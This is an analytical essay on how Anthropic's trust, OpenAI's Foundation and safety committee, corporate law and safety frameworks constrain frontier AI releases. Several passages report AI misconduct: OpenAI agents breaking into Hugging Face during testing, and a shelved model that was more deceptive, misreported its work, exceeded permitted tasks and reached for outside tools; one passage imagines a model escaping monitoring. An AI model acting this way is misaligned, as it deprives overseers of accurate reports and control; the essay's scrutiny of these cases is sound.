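*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written when stockholders alone could still override the trustees. It argued that the trust might lose its powers if it did anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders wouldn't have to use the override, because trustees who feared it might avoid a confrontation. The essay also criticised Anthropic for withholding the information needed to judge the trust, and inferred that the company benefited from the ambiguity.

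Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the trust improves on public benefit status alone, and defends the override as a failsafe for an experimental design.

Owners have reason to want a failsafe. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's old structure with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever owned. After a dispute involving the board, Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, and seven American states sold holdings worth almost $1 billion. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the magazine that the directors could do what they wanted, regardless of the damage to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them.

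Calling Anthropic's trustees powerless is too strong, because they can have authority even if others can override it, just as a president has a great deal of authority even though Congress can impeach him. But Anthropic has tried to reassure both investors and the public, who want opposite things from the trustees. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. If he was right, investors had less to fear from the trustees, but the public also had less reason to expect them to overrule the chief executive in an emergency.

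The new rule for dissolution weakens the original criticism, because investors now need the founders' consent to dissolve the trust. A better criticism is that the trust, though well protected against investors who want to make Anthropic abandon its mission, is much less well protected if the founders are the ones who abandon it. The founders direct the general vote, probably control the committee that must approve the seventh director, and can veto the trust's dissolution.

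### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation has broader powers of appointment. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%, but the Foundation controls the company through special voting rights that let it appoint every director and replace them at any time.

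However, when the reorganisation took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. To replace the company's board, those directors would have had to remove themselves from it. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would have no seat on the company's board.

That promise was one of several that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy both that the reorganisation wouldn't divert charitable assets to private investors. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

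Under these terms, OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only that mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI also promised to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The duty to disregard profit on safety questions is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, but its effect depends on what counts as a safety question. For example, releasing a model in September rather than December affects both safety and revenue, and a director who sees the choice as mainly commercial may apply the looser standard.

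As chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, Kolter may observe the company's board meetings. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable veto.

The committee's authority over training and internal use is less clear. It oversees safety practices in general, which should include how OpenAI trains and tests its models. Its power to require protective measures could be read as including a power to suspend a training run until those measures are in place. But the attorneys general's terms specifically mention halting releases and give the committee no equally explicit power to halt training or internal use. The Preparedness Framework doesn't provide that power either, because it leaves reversals to the board. The July attack on Hugging Face happened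 during testing, so the committee's explicit power to halt releases didn't apply.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

None of the other large American developers has a comparable outside body. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, as the Associated Press recalled, but it had no legal force.

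Mark Zuckerberg controls around 60% of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can propose safety measures at the annual meeting but can't pass them without him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Meta resisted activist shareholders on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder and gives each share one vote, so its directors answer to investors in the usual way.

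Elon Musk's xAI was founded as a Nevada public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk. At Anthropic, four founders have to agree before they can use their majority. At Meta and SpaceX, insiders who raise a safety objection ultimately have to persuade Mark Zuckerberg and Musk, respectively.

### What directors must try to find out

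Delaware law also requires directors to oversee a company's central risks, whether or not the company has a trust. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports these risks to the board, and they must respond to its warnings. Stockholders can sue directors who make no such effort or who knowingly ignore the system.

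In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell made little except ice cream, so food safety was central to its survival. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, didn't regularly discuss the subject and had no procedure that required managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying test results that apparently never reached the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations, but the court held that following regulations didn't show that the board itself had tried to monitor safety.

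Boeing's directors faced a similar case after the two 737 MAX crashes. In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery let stockholders proceed with claims that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, had no regular way of receiving safety reports, and had ignored the first crash as a warning. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In both cases, the judges assumed that the stockholders' allegations were true to decide whether the claims could continue, so neither ruling was a finding of liability.

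An AI developer would struggle to argue that dangerous model behaviour is a side issue. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies handled it irresponsibly. A board that received no reports about escaped agents or failed safeguards would resemble the boards in these cases. Anthropic's safety and risk committee and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee make such a claim harder to bring, provided managers report to them.

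The duty requires directors to try to obtain information, but not to choose the safest option once they have it. A system for gathering that information can satisfy the courts and still miss a serious problem. Directors who hear about a risk, discuss it and approve a release have usually met their obligation, even if the release turns out badly.

The remedy also covers only the company's losses, which stockholders sue to recover on its behalf. Someone harmed by a model can't use this duty to recover her own losses, and stockholders have little to claim if an accident does enormous harm to the public without costing the company much. The duty may still influence directors beforehand, because a finding of bad faith can make them personally liable.

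### Which powers reach which decisions

These documents give different people different powers at Anthropic and OpenAI. In the table below, "management" means the chief executive and the staff he delegates authority to.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chief executive | A board majority; the trust can act only through directors | A majority of OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace |
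| Block a release | Management or the board; the trust has no direct veto | Management, the board or the Safety and Security Committee |
| Halt training | Management or the board | Management or the board; the committee has no explicit power |
| See internal incident reports | Directors; trustees have no general right | Directors and the Safety and Security Committee |
| Change the rules | All seven co-founders and a shareholder majority can dissolve the trust | The Foundation and the company, with advance notice to the attorneys general of significant changes |
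| Enforce the rules in court | Mainly stockholders | Stockholders and, for the Foundation's charitable duties, the attorneys general |

The public has no direct place in the last row. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance the required interests if they own at least 2% of its shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. Many investors in Anthropic could meet this requirement, but they would rarely want to sue directors for putting too much weight on profit. Such a suit would also be hard to win, because the balancing duty gives directors so much latitude.

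The trust agreement has a similar weakness. Anthropic's lawyers explained in a 2023 account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company, or stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, could enforce it. If trustees neglected the public interest in a way that benefited the company and its investors, neither would have much reason to enforce the agreement.

OpenAI has an advantage here, because an attorney general can act for the public without owning shares. But the attorney general must first know about a problem, and OpenAI's promise of advance notice covers changes in governance, not individual decisions about models. If the attorney general learns about a dangerous training run from the news, it will probably be too late to stop it.

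Gadinis told the Associated Press that the disclosure that comes with a stock market listing could be as powerful a source of accountability as Anthropic's special governance arrangements, because investors would ask questions and the company would want their trust. Those questions will mostly concern risks to the share price, so disclosure probably works better for a public scandal than for a danger that nobody outside the company has noticed.

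Charters and share structures can determine who chooses a company's directors. Anthropic's trustees can appoint three board members whatever investors want, and OpenAI's Foundation can appoint the company's entire board. Neither structure can ensure that those directors will stop a particular model.

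## How boards and trusts have acted when tested

Directors who have the power to stop a model must still be willing to use that power, often against the wishes of a chief executive they know and staff who want to release the model. The best evidence of whether they will is how boards and trusts have acted so far, and there is very little of it. In the only known case of a frontier developer's board openly fighting its chief executive, the board lost.

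One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a legal power guarantees control, but a few successes are only weak evidence that a board will reliably use its power. If disputes were alike and independent, a board that gives way to management in 63% of serious disputes would still have about a one in twenty chance of standing firm in three out of three. The known cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders hear about a board that loses a public fight but not about a director who privately talks a chief executive out of a release.

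### OpenAI in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. The six directors were Sam Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They didn't need the investors' approval, and Microsoft, the largest investor, heard the news only shortly before the public did.

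The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep the company running without him. They appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many of these employees had a lot of money at stake because they held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. TIME reported that pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff had put Altman back in charge five days after the dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

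Some people concluded that the structure had failed and that any directors would have lost, because the power to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little control if staff can take their knowledge to the company's main supplier of computing power over a weekend. Toner and McCauley came close to this position in a 2024 Economist article quoted by TIME. They argued that self-regulation without outside oversight becomes unenforceable under the pressure of enormous profits, even when people have the best intentions.

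Others blamed the directors for using a sound structure badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the board had acted within its authority, but it had moved quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The directors also explained very little to the staff, who had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being told exactly what he was accused of.

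Both explanations are probably partly right. The directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had prepared a detailed public case, but preparing one would have meant telling more people, any of whom could have warned Altman. The episode is strong evidence that the power to appoint and dismiss executives doesn't by itself give a board control of a company whose main assets are its employees.

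Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety had some bearing on the decision. But the directors never asked staff to accept a delay because a particular model had failed a test. Employees who rebelled over an unexplained dismissal might have accepted such a delay.

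### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted more autonomy and continued funding from Google, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with, because they were asking its owner to keep paying for the research while giving up control of it. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their stewardship bodies while their leaders could still set the terms for large investors. DeepMind's experience suggests that a company has to create such a body early. We can't learn from it whether the body would have made DeepMind safer, since the founders never got to run the company that way.

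### How Anthropic's trustees have used their seats

Dario Amodei told TIME that watching OpenAI's crisis made him feel Anthropic had taken the right approach to governance. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the board within four years, as the company passed milestones based on time and fundraising. TIME, which had seen the incorporation documents, reported that Anthropic had passed the fundraising milestones by mid-2024. The trustees, who had been choosing one of five directors, were to choose two that July and three that November.

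The trustees filled the seats much more slowly than this schedule allowed. In 2024 they appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. A year later they added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed. The trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis in April 2026, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

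The trustees' appointees therefore became a majority of the board about seventeen months after the trustees were due to gain the right to choose one. Anthropic's announcements of the appointments don't explain the delay. Good directors are hard to recruit, and the trustees may have seen no urgency while they agreed with the founders. But a right to appoint directors gives no protection while the seats are empty, and during the delay the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the rest of the board. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, two months before those appointees gained a majority.

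The trustees have mostly chosen experienced business leaders. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. None of the four directors is an AI safety researcher, so they depend on others to interpret a difficult test result. Narasimhan does have relevant experience. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies must show regulators their evidence before they sell anything.

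The trust has lost some of its technical expertise. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. He resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined the trust and that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so management has at least a voice in choosing the people who are supposed to be independent of it.

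The public record of the trust consists of these appointments and departures, and it shows no dispute between the trustees and management. Bahl and Robinson both praised the company's leaders as they left. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, changed some of them in private, or avoided disputes they expected to lose.

### The delay of Mythos

Anthropic's best example of restraint came in April 2026, when it restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners. Internal tests had shown that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards against dangerous cyber, biological and chemical requests. Mythos stayed restricted.

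The company delayed a valuable product and used the time to add safeguards. But this didn't test whether the trust is independent, which would require the founders to want a release that the trust's directors thought unsafe. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the delay had been possible partly because the trust and the founders were "aligned", and that it came when they felt they were "leading the pack". Being ahead also meant the company risked losing less business by waiting, since customers had fewer good alternatives. Press reports attribute the decision to Anthropic as a company, so outsiders can't tell who proposed it or whether any director objected.

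Anthropic has also accepted a loss that it could not easily recover. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, negotiations broke down in February, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. This is useful evidence that the present leaders will sometimes give up business for a principle, but a trust exists mainly for times when the leaders are wrong or have been replaced.

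Gadinis thinks Anthropic's trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in the same article that the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

### OpenAI's committee and two versions of Astra

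OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since the company created it in May 2024. Altman was one of its four original leaders, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. He left that September, when Zico Kolter became chair, and its members later gained the power to halt a release.

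The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 was an obvious occasion to consider using that power. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, attributing it only to "we", as in its earlier posts about the model.

The committee let the release go ahead. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of them. Outsiders can't credit a committee with scrutiny they have no evidence of, although it can be effective without arguing with management in public.

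Six days after the release, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop a central method for training language models from human feedback. He had also been one of Anthropic's first trustees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

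Christiano's appointment gives the committee at least one member who can question technical claims in detail and has already committed publicly to taking the danger seriously. That makes it harder for the committee to approve something alarming without a serious argument. But he is only one member, and he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the world to judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and it is sensible to judge his own committee the same way.

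On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, but it did worse on alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, did not accurately describe what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which follows the original Wall Street Journal account, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe.

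The decision is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a planned release because of alignment tests. The company announced it at an awkward time, the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but published accounts attribute it only to the company. The committee may have insisted on it, or management may have decided before the committee had to act. The decision therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the committee would overrule Altman.

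OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or acts without permission, and GPT-6 Astra remained on sale in the meantime. By late October, Mowshowitz was expecting a version 6.2. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that failed a test for a danger they would never notice.

### Whether bad news reaches the directors

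Directors can act only on the information they receive. Under OpenAI's process, the committee oversees leadership's decisions, so managers have a lot of influence over what it sees unless safety staff or outside evaluators can reach it through another channel. Two disputes in 2026 raised doubts about how well this arrangement works.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the report and argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity,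 for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as disbanding a team. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Specialists who sit close to the engineers may notice problems sooner. But a danger that combines two subjects, such as a model using its cyber skills to escape monitoring while it works on its own successor, could be missed because each team covers only one of them. OpenAI responds that Jain sees all of it. Much therefore depends on one executive and on how freely that executive can speak to the committee.

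On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining the attack from outside. Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to the staff's communication with METR.

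In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak said the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never did.

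None of this establishes who is right. Companies must be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and a developer with powerful models has more reason than most to be strict. But Forlini reports that OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons, and even a justified dismissal can discourage others from raising concerns if they can't tell what the person did wrong. Korbak's job also made him a link between the staff who knew about the attack and the outsiders investigating it, so his removal matters more for the flow of information than an ordinary departure.

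The committee could help by examining such dismissals itself and reporting, without publishing private details, whether the evidence supports management's account. A review by the executives who made the decision would reassure far fewer people.

### Foundation-owned companies in other industries

AI companies are too young to show how stewardship works over decades, but foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for much longer. In Denmark, they control the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and several colleagues have studied these companies.

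*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their shares longer, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier comparisons found that foundation-owned companies were roughly as profitable as others, which surprised economists who expected a company without profit-seeking owners to become wasteful.

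In another study, of more than a hundred Danish companies, Henry Hansmann of Yale and Thomsen measured "managerial distance", the degree of separation between a foundation's board and the company the foundation owns. Companies with more distance tended to perform better financially. The finding is a correlation and concerns profits, but it suggests that OpenAI was right to promise fewer shared directors between its Foundation and the company, since a board that runs the business has difficulty supervising it as an owner.

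These studies support the claim that a foundation can be a patient and competent owner. Patience helps safety somewhat, because an owner who doesn't need good results this quarter can wait for another round of tests. But a company can survive for a century while harming people outside it, and low debt protects creditors more than the public. Slow turnover of managers could be a bad sign if the chief executive is reckless.

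The comparison has other limits. Drug regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk may sell a new medicine, so a good safety record there would not show what the foundation achieved by itself. Founders may also have been more likely to transfer companies to foundations if the companies were already stable. And the studies measure ordinary business outcomes over many years, whereas the concern about frontier AI is a rare disaster that might not be foreseeable from any company's record.

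Danish foundations sometimes use their power forcefully. In October 2025, after a disagreement over who should sit on Novo Nordisk's board, the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair took over. The foundation wanted faster change at a company that had lost ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs. The case shows that a controlling foundation can replace a board without the company collapsing, but here the foundation's aims were much the same as the investors'.

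### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in late 2026 gave its staff and investors new reasons to care about a delay. A private company's valuation usually changes when it raises money or arranges a sale of shares, perhaps a few times a year, while a listed company's share price changes every trading day. Harvard's Roberto Tallarita told NPR that the share price will react if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts profits, giving private investors reason to pressure the company.

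NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold a stake worth $232 billion, which averages about $44 million each, although the real distribution is certainly very uneven. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. If someone with the average holding sold that much, a 10% fall in the share price would still cost them about $4 million. Staff would know by the next morning roughly how much a decision had cost them. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with valuable equity helped reverse the board's decision in five days.

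Employees could also push for safety. Sarah Kreps told NPR that many people joined Anthropic because of its commitment to safety, although she expects the new wealth to increase tension inside the company. Resigning over a bad decision is easier for someone who has already sold enough shares to live comfortably than for someone whose wealth is all in unsold shares.

Charitable pledges somewhat reduce the personal financial stakes. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each with more than $4 billion from a stake worth over $20 billion. According to Mowshowitz, employees' votes through their special class of shares are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. The people with the most votes in that class therefore have less to gain personally from a high share price than their holdings suggest, though they may still want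 their charities to receive as much as possible.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. It also said that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, according to NDTV Profit. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim that the company misled them if it later holds back a model, and they give cautious directors some protection.

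Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $107 billion from the listing and a private placement. It owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Spread evenly, that is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Even with no revenue, the company's funds would cover those bills, though not its other expenses, for more than three years, so a few months' delay to one model would not threaten its survival. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. The company needs rapid growth to justify spending on that scale, so a long pause would be much harder to afford than a short one.

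On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and he promised not to bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making a weaker commitment, under which Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow the development of its models only if the rest of the industry does the same. If the trust's directors wanted Anthropic to slow down alone, they might have to persuade founders who had told investors that it would not.

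OpenAI's directors have more time before they face a daily share price. The company filed preliminary papers for its own listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan. Its employees already own valuable equity, however, and the delay gives them a reason to worry about any decision that might postpone the listing further.

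## What safety frameworks commit developers to, and how those commitments have changed

A company can more easily defend a delay to staff and investors if it promised the delay before anyone knew which model would be affected. Safety frameworks contain such promises, so a director who wants to hold a model back can cite one instead of relying on personal judgement. How much this helps depends on the promise's exact wording and whether the company can change it beforehand.

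### From a named harm to a decision

In most frameworks, the developer names a harm, works out how a model might contribute to it, and then sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where that contribution would become serious. Nearly every developer includes biological weapons among these harms.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, one threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021, according to METR's comparison of frameworks. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without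 generative AI. These fixed baselines are important because if developers compared each new model with last month's, every model would seem to add very little danger, even while the total grew.

Staff test such a threshold indirectly, because a direct test would mean helping novices build a weapon. Their methods include questions written with biologists and trials that compare how well people do with and without the model. A very poor score can rule out the danger, but a good score is less conclusive because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials.

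The developer then matches safeguards to the threshold. Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against model theft. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate judges whether the safeguards are good enough, while at Google DeepMind an internal governance body reviews a safety case and decides on general release.

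Developers also need a way to record exceptions and breaches. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy and has a procedure for staff to report suspected breaches. In February 2026 it widened the procedure so that staff could also ask informally whether something might be a breach.

At each step, the choice of verb determines how much the developer has promised.

| Developer | Operative words | What the developer can still decide |
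|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "do not deploy" models at the High level until their risks are "sufficiently minimized" | How much risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | "will maintain or improve on" its present protections against biological misuse | Which new protections are at least as good |
| Anthropic | "aim to" submit risk reports to outside reviewers | Whether a particular report gets a review |
| Google DeepMind | models at a critical level "may pose heightened risk" without safeguards | Whether a particular model does |
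| Meta | "will stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | Whether its mitigations have worked |
| xAI | thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize" | Whether to use them at all |

OpenAI's sentence is among the firmest in the table, but to show that the company had broken it, an outsider would have to prove that the remaining risk was too high, and OpenAI hasn't said how high that is. By December 2025, nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development, each up by one since March. These counts include any written stopping rule, whether it uses a number or a word like "sufficiently".

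### What graders found in twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured the texts against a stricter standard, using 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies on each criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

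Their ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, which is the highest probability the company will accept for a harm of a given severity. The company then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguard. To use invented numbers, if the model raises novices' success rate in a laboratory trial by half, the company must have filters that stop 99.9% of weapons questions from skilled attackers, or else pause.

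Anthropic came closest to this ideal with a score of 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of each competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
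| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow arrangements that other industries have used for decades. But the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Even the highest scores for risk analysis were low, which may be more excusable because some of the methods don't exist yet.

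Three of the weakest areas concern basic information about risk. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. They mostly described research they hoped to do on the danger of losing control of a model.

The scores reflect whether a framework's text contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or how the company behaves. A developer could run excellent controls and write a vague policy, or do the reverse, and a company could raise its score by adding paragraphs. But when scores are low because the language is vague, they show that an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. That is a reason to doubt the frameworks as a means of accountability, whether or not the companies are careful in practice.

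### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's revisions to its policy show what the company did when a rule became difficult to follow, which a grade can't show. It published four versions in the first twenty-nine months and five more between February and July 2026.

The first revision followed Anthropic's review of its own compliance. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Publicly reporting a three-day delay suggests the company takes its rules seriously, but one of its remedies was to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

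In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the level it required for models that could help novices make biological weapons. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Few companies could have stopped such insiders, so the change may have made the text more accurate, but Anthropic also met the standard partly by redefining it.

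The February 2026 change was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this pledge to pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of the company's own goals, and regular Risk Reports.

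Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. It presents the latter as recommendations for the industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Even the goals in its roadmap are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", though the company promises to grade itself against them. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

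Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument in the policy is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors raced ahead.

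Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy and had pushed for the change for about a year, defended Anthropic against the charge that it had broken its word. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

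Critics answered that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if others adopted equivalent policies, it could easily have said so. They are right about the wording, because the opening sentence of Version 2.2 contains no such condition. But Karnofsky is right that the company never gave up its power to amend the text, so it could withdraw the unconditional promise readers relied on at any time.

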